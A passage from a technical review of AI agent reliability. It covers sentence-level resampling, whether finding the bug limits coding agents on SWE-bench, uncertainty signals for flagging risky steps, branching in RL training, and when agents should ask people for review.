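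In one failed edit, the new instruction told the agent to go straight to the bottom of a web page, where the paper it needed was linked, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single screen. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits solved three cases in which they had previously failed. Reaching the bottom of a long page had been a hard step for that agent because it lacked the tool, which a better plan could not fix.

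*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) samples a new action from the same agent at a chosen step and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. Its tests so far use only synthetic models.

### Resampling within a single answer

Researchers can make the same kind of measurement within a single model answer, where there is no environment to rebuild. They cut the text at some point, let the model finish it many times, and compare the final answers. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) did this for individual tokens. At each position, it substituted other tokens the model was likely to produce, then sampled completions. A forking token is one whose replacement leads to a very different outcome.

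Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, worked with whole sentences. They chose ten difficult maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect answer to each. The answers averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers generated 100 completions from each sentence. The importance of sentence $S_i$ is

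$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big] .$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of final answers when the model keeps $S_i$. The other distribution is of final answers when the model instead writes a sentence $T_i$ with a different meaning. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows the more they differ.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier conclusion mattered more than those that carried out calculations. But when the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, calculations changed the answer most, because a model can't use the result of a calculation it hasn't done yet. Once the model has chosen a plan, however, it will usually do the calculation that follows. Judging a sentence by how much it changes the immediate answer therefore credits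 the calculation with a result that the plan had largely settled.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the coding agent runs they read closely. The chance of success often fell when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis, before it wrote the wrong fix. The parallel is loose because Bogdan and colleagues' measure counts any change in the final answers, even from one wrong answer to another. Both studies also chose problems that the model sometimes solves, where a single choice can change the outcome most.

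## Whether finding the bug is the hard step for coding agents

The projects in SWE-bench Verified contain an average of 764 Python files (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, 2025), and most repairs change only one. Finding that file, and the right place in it, is therefore an obvious candidate for a coding agent's hard step. Researchers can test this by telling the agent where the bug is and counting how many more bugs it fixes.

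### What counts as finding the bug

In SWE-bench, the agent receives a bug report and a copy of the project. It usually writes a short script to reproduce the fault, searches for names from the report, reads the likely files, edits the code and runs some tests. After it submits, the benchmark runs tests the agent has not seen, and the bug counts as fixed if they pass.

Bug localization means finding the file, function or lines that must change. Researchers score it against the reference patch, which is the change the project's developers made to fix the bug. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), for example, counts the files and lines that the developers changed, and the functions around those lines, as the correct answers. It scores agents by F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct answers that the agent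 gave). If the developers changed two files and the agent names three, only one of them correct, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4.

Under this scoring, a valid fix in a different place counts as a miss. For example, if a function crashes on an empty value, the developers may have made the function accept empty values, while an agent corrects the code that passes one. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, compared successful patches by the same model for the same bug in SWE-bench Verified. The patches changed different files in 11.6% of cases and different lines in 39.3%. In a fifth of the tasks, the developers only added lines, so no existing line is the correct answer.

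### The chance of a fix as a product

If "found" means that the agent finds the place in the reference patch, then

$$P(\text{fixed}) = P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{fixed} \mid \text{found}) + P(\text{fixed, not found}) ,$$

where the last term covers valid fixes elsewhere.

Shi and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified using mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The model opened a file from the reference patch in 99.0% of 500 runs and fixed 73.4% of the bugs. If it fixed none of the bugs in the five runs where it never opened such a file, it fixed 74.1% of the others ($0.734 / 0.990 = 0.741$). Opening such a file in every run would then raise its success rate to only 74.1%, even if those five bugs were as easy to fix as the rest.

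Luna also found the file quickly, after 1.6 steps on average in runs of about 12. The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite needed about five steps and found the file in 96.6% of runs, but it fixed only 57.8% of the bugs. At most 17 of its 211 failures happened because it never opened the right file.

Opening a file is an easy standard, though. An agent can read the right file and still not know which function to change.

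### Telling the agent where the bug is

To test this, Shi and colleagues gave Luna the correct files in one set of runs and the correct symbols (functions, methods or classes) in another. In a third set, they gave it a description of the bug's cause that an agent wrote after seeing the reference patch. They repeated the experiment with bug reports from which an agent had removed clues to the bug's location. Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Loc2Repair*, gave the correct files to three weaker open models, also in mini-SWE-agent. The table shows the share of bugs fixed.

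| Model and tasks | No help | Files | Symbols | Cause | Symbols and cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 73.4% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 77.8% | 80.0% |
| Luna, the same with location clues removed | 68.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 81.4% |
| Luna, SWE-bench Multimodal | 33.3% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| Luna, bugs from SWE-bench Pro | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
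| Qwen3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 53.4% | 60.8% | | | |
| Gemma4-26B, SWE-bench Verified | 43.2% | 49.8% | | | |
| GLM-4.7, SWE-bench Verified | 37.4% | 46.6% | | | |

On the original reports, Luna fixed only four more of the 500 bugs when given the correct files. That could easily be chance, because Luna attempted each task only once per condition and dozens of outcomes change from one run to the next. The correct symbols added 14 fixes, slightly more than chance would usually produce. Symbols and cause together added 33, but Luna still failed on 100 bugs. If finding the bug were Luna's one hard step, as it is for the imaginary agent B, this help should have brought its success rate close to 100%.

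Given the right symbols, Luna used 27% fewer tokens. So for this agent, searching for the bug raises compute use more than it raises the failure rate.

Finding the file matters more for the weaker models. Giving them the correct files turned 12% to 16% of their failures into fixes, compared with 3% for Luna. Part of that gain may come from saving time. Al Awad and Ivanov counted a run as failed if it produced no patch within 30 minutes, and providing the correct files shortened runs by about two and a half minutes on average.

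Removing the clues from reports also lowered Luna's success rate, by five points. Giving Luna the correct files restored four of those points.

The gain from describing the cause is harder to interpret because a precise description of the cause often implies the fix, even though the instructions ruled out any mention of the location or the fix. An agent told that a function sorts dates as if they were text hardly has to work out what to change.

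*On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini no tools and asked it to write a patch in one attempt. It fixed 3.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified when given no files and 56.2% when given the correct ones. Sepidband and colleagues call files the dominant factor, but without them the model saw none of the project's code. The comparison therefore measures the value of seeing the code at all, which is much greater than the value of finding the right file in a project the agent can search.

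Their finer comparisons resemble Luna's results. Adding the correct functions and other elements raised the success rate to 59.0%, and adding the exact lines raised it to 59.8%. Adding related files instead, without marking any functions or lines, raised it to 60.6%. So seeing how the surrounding code works helped about as much as knowing exactly where to edit. Even the best of 61 combinations left 183 of the 500 bugs unfixed.

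### Localizers in pipelines and in agents

Localization was more plausibly the bottleneck in earlier systems. Agentless, from 2024, replaced the agent that chooses its own steps with three fixed stages of localization, repair and validation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if the first stage of such a pipeline omits a file, no later stage can use it, however capable the repair model is.

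Better localizers help such pipelines. *OrcaLoca* (2025) combined a new localizer with Agentless's editing stage and fixed 41.0% of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, 6.3 percentage points more than Agentless alone. *IssueExec* (2026) replaced only the localization stage of Agentless and raised its success rate from 32.0% to 37.7%. *LocAgent* (2025), in which a model explores a graph of how a project's parts depend on one another, also reports that Agentless fixed more bugs when it used the new localizer.

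The gains disappeared when Shi and colleagues gave such suggestions to agents that could search for themselves. They tested six localizers, including LocAgent and OrcaLoca, with three models on SWE-bench Verified and on Defects4J, a collection of 854 Java bugs. Success rates fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons, by up to 4.5 points, and rose by 0.4 points in the other. No single loss was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The losses also aren't independent, because the three localizers tested with each model on each benchmark were compared with the same runs without suggestions. If those runs happened to go well, all three localizers would look worse. The results are good evidence that the suggestions don't help much, but weaker evidence that they do harm.

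The suggestions brought agents to the right file sooner, but hardly more often, since agents nearly always found it without them. Wrong suggestions could also lower the success rate. On the 106 bugs where OrcaLoca suggested no correct location, Luna's success rate fell from 60.4% to 48.1%. Where OrcaLoca's first suggestion was correct, the rate rose only from 79.2% to 80.1%.

Even without suggestions, Luna fixed 79.2% of the bugs that OrcaLoca located correctly and 60.4% of those OrcaLoca missed. Bugs that are easy to find tend to be easy to fix, so simply comparing success rates for well-located and badly located bugs would overstate how much localization helps.

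Weaker agents may still benefit from a localizer. In Al Awad and Ivanov's tests, suggestions from two small localizer models raised the average success rate of the three repair models by more than four percentage points, although the localizers' first suggestion was right only 61% to 65% of the time.

### Failures after the agent has found the file

Some researchers have instead read failed runs and sorted them by the stage that went wrong. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) found an error in locating the bug in 51.3% of Agentless's failures. For two agents that could revise their work, about half of the failures involved errors in the later cycle of testing and revising. On easy tasks, errors in locating the bug still accounted for about 40% of these two agents' failures.

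*BLAgent* (2026) gave Agentless a more accurate file localizer and examined 177 bugs it failed to fix. In 158 of them (89%), Agentless had the right file and failed later. But it must also choose functions and lines within that file, so some of the 158 were also failures to find the bug. *The Recall Trap* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that give a model a fixed amount of code. A search setting chosen to maximise recall led to fewer fixes, because the excerpts could come from the right file but leave out the lines that had to change.

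*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) reports that errors of strategy and logic were the largest group of failures for mini-SWE-agent, with 90 cases (37%). Only 17 cases (about 7%) were fixes in the wrong layer of the software or with too narrow a scope. The boundary between these groups is blurred. If a bug affects three functions and the agent repairs one, a reader could call that an incomplete fix or an incomplete search.

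The same taxonomy has a separate stage for understanding the problem. For instance, an agent may misread a request for a clearer error message as a request to remove the error. Telling it which function to edit would not correct that misunderstanding, and might lead it to make the wrong change there sooner.

### Runs lost before the first edit

In restart experiments, Shen and colleagues found that the decisive step, where the chance of success fell most, came no later than the first edit in 35 of the first agent's 47 failed runs. This seems at first to contradict the finding that agents easily reach the right file, because many runs were in trouble before the agent had changed any code.

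The two findings are consistent if the agent reaches the right code and then misunderstands it, as in the Matplotlib run described earlier. A localization score based on the files the agent opened would count that run as a success. The advantage of describing the cause to Luna on SWE-bench Verified supports this explanation, although the description may also have hinted at the fix.

Only 6% of the decisive steps were edits. Reads made up 81% of the decisive steps, but they also made up 75% of all steps. What we can conclude from the 35 runs also depends on how long agents read before they edit. If the first edit came halfway through a typical run, about half of all steps would precede it even if those steps were no more important than later ones. The exact position of the decisive step is also uncertain.

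The agent solved each of these tasks in some other attempts, so a wrong diagnosis in one run could be a slip or a failure at a moderately hard step.

### Remembered files and faulty tests

Agents may find files quickly in SWE-bench Verified because the models remember them. Liang and colleagues gave ten models only the name of a project and a bug report, and asked which file needed to change. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks without seeing any code. When the researchers left out reports that contained a file path or an import statement, o3 was still right on 70%. On bugs from other popular projects outside SWE-bench, no model got much more than half right.

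Some of this is ordinary knowledge of how a project is organised, which an experienced developer would also have. But all ten models did worse on newer reports from the same projects, which suggests they had memorised particular tasks. They may have memorised the repairs too. Given only the code before each change, Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of tasks, though some matches may be guesses, since a short change can be easy to guess. If newer models such as Luna have memorised similar material, the benchmark makes both finding and fixing bugs look easier than they would be in an unfamiliar project.

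Bug reports often contain good clues, so Luna's speed doesn't depend on memory alone. Shi and colleagues read 40 runs in which agents received no suggestions. In 30 of them, the agent began by searching for a name from the bug report or the failing test, and in seven it opened a file that the clues identified directly.

Faulty tests create a different bias: they make fixing a bug look harder relative to finding it. When a test rejects a correct patch, the benchmark records a failure to fix the bug even though the agent both found and fixed it. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

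In the extreme case, all 82 flawed problems would be among Luna's 133 failures, leaving only 51 failures of its own. The four fixes added by the correct files would still be a small share of those 51, but the 33 added by symbols and cause together could be almost two thirds. Some of those 33 may instead be flawed problems, because a description based on the reference patch can help an agent produce the specific behaviour a narrow test requires. The evidence that Luna rarely fails for lack of the right file is therefore stronger than the evidence about how often it fails for lack of a correct diagnosis.

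### Newer benchmarks and the limits of the claim

SWE-bench Pro is a better test of whether the result for files depends on memory, because its bugs come from projects whose licences make their use in training less likely. Its repairs also change an average of 3.85 files, compared with 1.25 in SWE-bench Verified. Luna fixed 111 of the 221 bugs without help and 115 when given the correct files, a much smaller gain than we would expect if location were the main obstacle. No form of help added more than eight fixes, and Luna failed on 104 bugs even when it was given both the symbols and the cause.

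In SWE-bench Multimodal, where bug reports include images such as screenshots, Luna fixed nine more of the 480 tasks when given the correct symbols and 32 more when given a description of the cause. Luna seems to have had more trouble working out what was wrong than where to look.

Finding the bug is a bottleneck for fixed pipelines that cannot go back and search again, and a partial one for weaker agents and for bug reports with few clues. An agent like Luna rarely fails on public projects because it can't locate the file. Its remaining failures could come from a hard diagnosis, a repair that takes many coordinated edits, or slips along the way, and single runs with the location supplied can't distinguish these causes.

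Finding the bug may still be the hard step in private codebases that no model saw in training, especially when the person reporting the fault can describe only its symptoms. An experiment to test this would need to combine private code with symptom-only reports, since Shi and colleagues removed the clues only from reports about well-known projects. It would also need to run the agent several times on each bug, with and without the correct location, to show whether knowing the location lets the agent usually fix bugs it otherwise never fixes.

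## Spending checks, samples and human review on uncertain steps

If most of a task's risk lies in a few steps, checking those steps should prevent more failures than spreading the same number of checks over the whole task. This requires identifying the risky steps during the run.

### What well-placed checks could gain

Suppose a task has 100 steps, of which 98 each have an error probability of 0.001 and two each have an error probability of 0.3. An agent that can't recover from errors completes it with probability $0.999^{98} \times 0.7^2 \approx 44\%$, and the two hard steps account for 88% of the total risk. If a check catches and corrects 80% of the errors at the step where it is used, checking a hard step lowers its error probability from 0.3 to 0.06.

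| Steps checked | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Ten, but neither hard step | 45% |
| Ten at random | 48% |
| Ten, including one hard step | 60% |
| Ten, including both hard steps | 81% |
| All hundred | 87% |

If a few steps carry most of the risk, ten checks on those steps give most of the benefit of a hundred checks. For agent A, whose hundred steps are equally risky, ten checks raise the success rate only from 50% to 53%, no matter which steps they cover.

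These figures assume that the checker is as good at hard steps as at easy ones, which probably isn't true of a second copy of the same model. If its errors have what THERP calls "high" dependence on the agent's, it catches only 35% of the agent's errors at a hard step. Checking both hard steps then raises the success rate to 59% instead of 81%.

The table's figures also hold only if checks never spoil a correct step. If checking turns 1% of correct steps into errors, checking all hundred steps lowers the success rate to 32%, while checking only the two hard ones raises it to 79%. So choosing which steps to check can matter even when checks take no time or compute. For a similar reason, *LEAD* looks ahead only where a model's answers differ.

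### Confidence at the moment of an error

Researchers use four main signals to find risky steps. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Disagreement measures how much several samples of the next action differ. Stated confidence is the model's estimate, when prompted, of the probability that it is right. Learned step scores come from a model trained to rate steps, or from how training changed the agent itself.

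Few studies test these signals against errors at individual steps, because few benchmarks label every step. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, compares uncertainty with the outcomes of whole runs because τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, has no labels for single turns.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses exact error labels from ALFWorld, the household simulation, whose built-in planner can calculate how many steps remain to the goal. A step counts as an error if it increases that number. The researchers analysed 512 runs by Qwen3.5-9B and 416 by Llama-3.1-8B, each limited to 50 steps. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in its action and in its eventual success.

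Checking the steps where Qwen and Llama stated low confidence would probably have missed many of their first errors. At the first error of a run, Qwen's confidence in its action averaged 86% and Llama's 84%. Over the first ten steps, Qwen's average confidence was 22.5 points below the share of steps it got right, so it was at most 77.5%. Qwen was therefore more confident at its first errors than at a typical early step. Llama got about 96% of steps right, and its confidence was 11 to 13 points below that, so it was about as confident at its first errors as it typically was.

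Catching the first error might not have saved many of these runs anyway. After that error, Qwen got back to its earlier distance from the goal in 60% of its runs, but only 10% of the runs succeeded. So in at least half of the runs with an error, Qwen made up the lost distance and still failed.

The agents' forecasts of eventual success were worse. Over the last ten steps, Qwen's were 42 points too high and Llama's 83 points too high. The step number alone predicted the outcome better than either agent did, because failing runs tend to last longer. On short question-answering tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts ranked its runs better than the step number did, but they were still about 25 points too high early in the run.

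Multiplying the confidence of each step, as in the product rule, makes such errors larger. Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated questions. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 16 to 20 points for single answers and 36 to 53 points for whole chains.

### Predicting the failure of a whole run

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested when uncertainty begins to predict failure in research tasks, where agents search the web for hard-to-find answers. They ran five open models eight times on each question from three benchmarks. They scored each uncertainty signal by AUROC, the chance that the signal ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, where guessing gives 0.5.

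At the end of a run, stated confidence scored 0.74 to 0.92, depending on the model and benchmark, while token entropy scored 0.47 to 0.75. Disagreement among the final answers of eight runs scored 0.78 to 0.84 for the two models tested, but it can be measured only after all eight runs have finished.

Halfway through a run, no signal averaged more than 0.60. If a monitor had flagged every run with a stated confidence below 80% at that point, 68% of the flagged runs would have failed, compared with 62% of all runs. If it had applied the same rule at the end, 95% of the flagged runs would have been failures, but it would have missed more than half of all failures.

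Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs. An agent may be right to have low confidence in a line of search, but if it soon drops that line, its low confidence does little to predict the run's outcome. These results therefore don't show that stated confidence is useless for finding bad steps.

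On TerminalBench, commands change files and agents switch approach less often. Confidence stated halfway through a task scored 0.66 to 0.78 there for the three models tested, so a monitor may work better for command-line agents than for web research agents.

Token probabilities may also become less reliable as a model writes more. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence based on these probabilities and the correctness of the final answer. The gap grew from 19 to 31 points over eight steps of written reasoning. These were single answers, though, produced without tools or an environment.

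### Step scores from training

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, obtained step scores without training a separate judge. They compared a model after reinforcement learning, $\pi^*$, with an earlier version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In situation $s$, action $a$ gets the score

$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} .$$

The score is positive if training made the action more likely, and the constant $\beta$ sets its scale. In theory, the score measures how much better the action is than the average action in that situation, if training reached its optimum and the researchers have the version of the model from which reinforcement learning started. They usually had only the publicly released base model, which may not be that version.

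On τ²-bench, the score predicted whether a run would succeed with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 on airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on shop tasks. Self-Certainty, a confidence measure based on token probabilities, scored 0.49 to 0.84 on airline tasks and 0.37 to 0.61 on shop tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, beat the new score for three of the four models on shop tasks. Oh and colleagues chose the best way to combine the step scores separately for each application, which favors their method. However, they report that a single fixed rule also beat the alternatives.

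These numbers are for whole runs. The researchers also tested single steps, by checking whether the lowest-scoring step in a failed run matched the human label in Who&When. Their score did about as well on the hand-crafted runs as a model trained for that job, but the task was difficult for every method.

### Why consistent errors stay hidden

Entropy and disagreement measure how much a model's choices vary, so they can't reveal an error the model makes every time. Suppose a step has one right action and one plausible wrong one. The table shows what each signal would detect, and how often voting with a required lead of three would pick the right action.

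| Chance of the wrong action | Two samples disagree | Entropy of the choice | Right action wins the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.01 bits | almost always |
| 30% | 42% | 0.88 bits | 93% |
| 70% | 42% | 0.88 bits | 7% |
| 99% | 2% | 0.08 bits | almost never |

If an agent makes the same mistake each time it fails a step, its samples disagree as much at a 30% error rate as at a 70% one, but extra votes help at the first rate and hurt at the second. A step it almost always gets wrong then shows little disagreement, so it looks nearly as safe as a routine one. If the mistakes vary, disagreement can reveal even a step that the agent always fails.

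Token entropy has the further problem that it can be high when nothing important is undecided, for instance when a model could use either of two synonyms. What matters is whether the possible actions lead to different outcomes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, give a formula for this. Let $q(s,a)$ be the chance of eventual success after action $a$ in state $s$, and $h(s)$ its average over the actions the agent might take. If the agent's action is replaced by one drawn from its successful runs through the same state, the chance of success rises on average by

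$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}[q(s,a)]}{h(s)} .$$

Replacing a word with its synonym gains nothing, because the variance is zero. Suppose instead that the agent picks a good action 70% of the time, after which it succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise picks an action that makes the run fail. Its average chance of success is 56%, the variance is 0.134, and the expected gain is 24 percentage points. The formula doesn't apply to a state from which the agent never succeeds, because there are no successful runs to draw on.

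### Judging a single decision

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, show that a model can prefer the wrong action even when it could identify the right one. They tested decision models, which assign a probability to each given option and choose among them without writing any text. In ALFWorld, for example, an agent may have to heat a mug before putting it on a table. They collected 116 states where the agent had reached the destination with an object it still had to heat, cool or clean.

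One decision model, JEV, gave 64% of its probability to putting the object down and only 15% to actions towards the step that had to come first, so in this case taking more samples would usually have favoured the wrong action. When the researchers removed putting the object down from the goal, the probability of the right actions rose to 78%. Advising the models to consider dependencies changed their success rates by only −3 to +5 points.

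The same models judged actions better when they were also given what happened next. JEV's average score for the first action of a successful continuation was 0.41 when it was given only the part of the run up to that action, and 0.59 when it was given the whole run. The scores also depended on the question. When JEV was asked whether each action had helped, it scored actions that achieved a subgoal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. The gap was only 0.05 when it was asked whether the task would succeed.

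This hindsight is available for training, but not for checks during a run. Liu and colleagues added JEV's judgments of completed runs to the rewards used to train a small agent, and the agent's success rate rose from 72.8% to 82.9%. JEV completed only 42.9% of the same tasks when it attempted them itself. When Liu and colleagues instead asked JEV about eventual success, the trained agent reached only 69.3%, less than without JEV.

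*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge recorded agent steps, with questions such as which action to take, whether a proposed step is correct and whether the task is finished. JEV, Decision-2.0-Vega-27B and Qwen3.5-9B each answered 67.8% correctly. On complete tasks, the study's best model, Gemma-4-31B, succeeded 32.9% of the time.

At that accuracy, most warnings would be false. Suppose a checker judges 68% of steps correctly, whether the steps are right or wrong, and 3% of steps are wrong. It would flag about a third of all steps, and only 6% of the flagged steps would be wrong. Such a checker could help decide which steps get a more thorough check, but it shouldn't overrule the agent by itself.

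### Extra samples at equal cost

A fair comparison between focusing effort on uncertain steps and spreading it evenly must count the effort of finding those steps. Sampling two actions at every step of a 100-step task to see where they disagree takes 100 extra calls before any check takes place.

In *Don't Overthink It*, Sethi (2026) tested a method that samples two actions at each step and takes more samples, up to eight, only if they disagree. On 30 simple household tasks, each run with three random seeds, a 3-billion-parameter model used an average of 16 calls per task with this method and 47 when it took eight samples at every step. Both approaches had a success rate of 36.7%, as did taking a single sample per step, which used six calls.

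The method therefore avoided about three quarters of the extra calls needed to sample eight times per step, but those calls had no measurable benefit. Sethi suggests that the model was too weak at planning for repeated sampling to help. If the same wrong action kept winning the vote, neither method could have corrected it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) keeps the total number of samples fixed and gives more of them to questions on which earlier answers disagreed. This raised average accuracy by up to 2.3% compared with giving every question the same number. The gain comes from how the samples are distributed, but the method distributes them across separate questions, not across the steps of a run.

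Choosing among finished runs also separates how much a signal helps from how much more compute helps. Oh and colleagues used several scoring methods to choose one run from the same eight runs of each task. The table shows how often the chosen run succeeded, averaged over four benchmarks.

| | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One run without random sampling | 33.4% | 54.6% |
| Random choice from eight runs | 33.1% | 54.7% |
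| Choice by ThinkPRM-14B, a trained step scorer | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Choice by the score from reinforcement learning | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

Seven extra runs did not help without a way to recognise the good ones, and a scorer trained on reasoning steps barely helped. As with Scout, selection happened after the runs had finished, so these results don't show that checking uncertain steps during a run would work.

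Li and colleagues compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One method stopped during the run to reflect and replan whenever confidence fell below 80%. The other waited for the final answer and, if confidence was below 90%, started again after telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting was more accurate for both models on all three benchmarks, with similar numbers of steps. The methods differ in both when they act and what they do, so either difference could explain the gap. Restarting randomly chosen runs as a comparison would have shown how much the confidence signal contributed. Fresh starts also helped Shen and colleagues' coding agent, but choosing when to restart took a lot of computation because it required hundreds of continuations.

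An agent can also switch to a stronger model at uncertain steps. In Chen and colleagues' tests of decisions outside agent tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 81.1% of the time and the faster GPT-6 Luna 71.2%. They estimated that such a reasoning model costs about 70 times as much as a fast one. Using the stronger model for ten steps out of 100 would therefore make a run about eight times as expensive as using the fast model throughout, compared with 70 times for using the stronger model at every step. These figures don't show that switching would be worth the expense, since nobody in the study switched models partway through a run. To measure the benefit of choosing uncertain steps, researchers would also need to try the stronger model at ten random steps.

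### Branching during training

In reinforcement learning, the "checks" are extra attempts that start from a chosen point in a run and are used to train the agent. The usual method, GRPO, starts several attempts at the beginning of each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, added extra attempts from intermediate points of failed runs. They favoured points that were late in the run, which fresh attempts seldom reach, but from which the model could probably still recover. If $r$ is the position of a point as a fraction of the run, the chance of choosing it is proportional to

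$$r^{\gamma}\, \sigma(w r + b) .$$

The first factor favours late points, and the second estimates the chance of recovery, using values of $w$ and $b$ updated from earlier attempts. Making all eight extra attempts per failed run at one point gave better results than making four at each of two points in the same training time. This supports concentrating effort, but not specifically on uncertain steps, because the formula doesn't measure uncertainty.

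On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a small model reached 67.7% with this method and 66.2% with GRPO and 64 attempts per problem. A method that branched at high-entropy tokens reached 65.5%. On two benchmarks of questions that require several searches, the new method scored 45.1% and 43.9%, while branching at random points scored 42.4% and 43.7%. Guo and colleagues also changed how the model learns from the extra attempts, so not all of these differences come from where the branches start.

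Zhao and colleagues' method, TriGRPO, used successful runs to decide where to branch. When a new run reached a state that a successful run had also reached, but was about to take a different action, TriGRPO started a branch that copied the successful action. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld by model size, in billions of parameters.

| Training method | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no branching | 72.8% | 72.9% | 77.6% |
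| GiGPO, no branching, credit for single steps | 86.7% | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| Tree-GRPO, branching at random | 86.7% | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| TriGRPO, branching where a successful run acted differently | 88.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% |

For the two larger models, TriGRPO beat random branching by 16.5 points while generating about a third fewer tokens, so extra compute can't explain the gain. Better targeting may not explain all of it either, because TriGRPO also trains the agent to imitate the successful actions and assigns credit for them differently. For the same models, GiGPO came within three to six points of TriGRPO without any branching, by comparing what happened after different actions in the same state.

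### When an agent should ask a person

Human review is expensive, so an agent needs a rule for when to ask for it. In the 100-step example, suppose the agent samples two actions at each step and asks a person whenever the two actions differ. If the person always answers correctly, the success rate rises from 44% to 83%, with about one question per run. If the two hard steps each have an error rate of 99% instead, the agent asks only about once in four runs, mostly at easy steps, and almost never completes the task.

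KnowNo, a method for robots that Allen Ren and colleagues published in 2023, sets the threshold for asking with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that provides a guarantee without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. The robot's language model assigns a probability to each possible next action. The developers first collect $n$ situations in which they know the right action, and calculate for each

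$$s_i = 1 - p(\text{right action}) .$$

To allow a miss rate of $\varepsilon$, they sort these scores from smallest to largest and set $\hat q$ to the one in position $(n+1)(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. If exactly one action remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks for help. With $n = 99$ situations and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps actions with a probability of at least 25%. The kept actions will then include the right one at least 90% of the time, provided that new situations resemble the earlier ones.

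If JEV had given the two actions its average probabilities of 64% and 15%, a 25% threshold would not have triggered a question about the unheated mug, because only the wrong action would have remained. A threshold below 15% would have triggered one, but it would also trigger more questions at steps where JEV was right.

The guarantee also holds only on average across steps. If it allows misses at 2% of steps, an agent can meet it and still miss the right action at both hard steps of every 100-step run. KnowNo addresses this by calibrating on whole sequences, each scored by its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the complete task. This requires calibration tasks similar to those the agent will face, and a list of possible actions at each step. Coding agents rarely have such a list. A later robotics method, *Introspective Planning* (2024), keeps the conformal threshold but first shows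 the model examples of reasoning about ambiguous instructions, to reduce unnecessary questions.

Current agents don't reliably stop to ask even when a task is designed to require it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned about half the credit on the few such tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*.

Reviewers also get worse when nearly everything they see is correct. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fatigue also makes reviewers miss more. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watching for rare signals missed more of them within half an hour. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that over-reliance on automation affects experts as well as novices, especially when they have other work to do.

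In the example, a reviewer asked to approve all 100 steps would see an error in fewer than 1% of them, compared with 30% for a reviewer who saw only the two hard steps. Reviewing only the hard steps should therefore keep people more attentive as well as save time. But this requires a signal that identifies the hard steps, and reviewers who trust the signal too much may assume that every step it doesn't flag is safe.

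### Irreversible steps

The value of reviewing a step depends on how large a loss an error would cause, as well as how likely the error is. If $p$ is the probability of an error, $c$ the chance that the reviewer catches it, and $L$ the loss if nobody does, the review is worth $p \times c \times L$. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of sending a $20,000 payment to the wrong account, and the money can't be recovered. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, a check is worth $16. If the same agent has a 50% chance of choosing a useless search query, and trying another costs one cent, a check by the same reviewer is worth less than half a cent.

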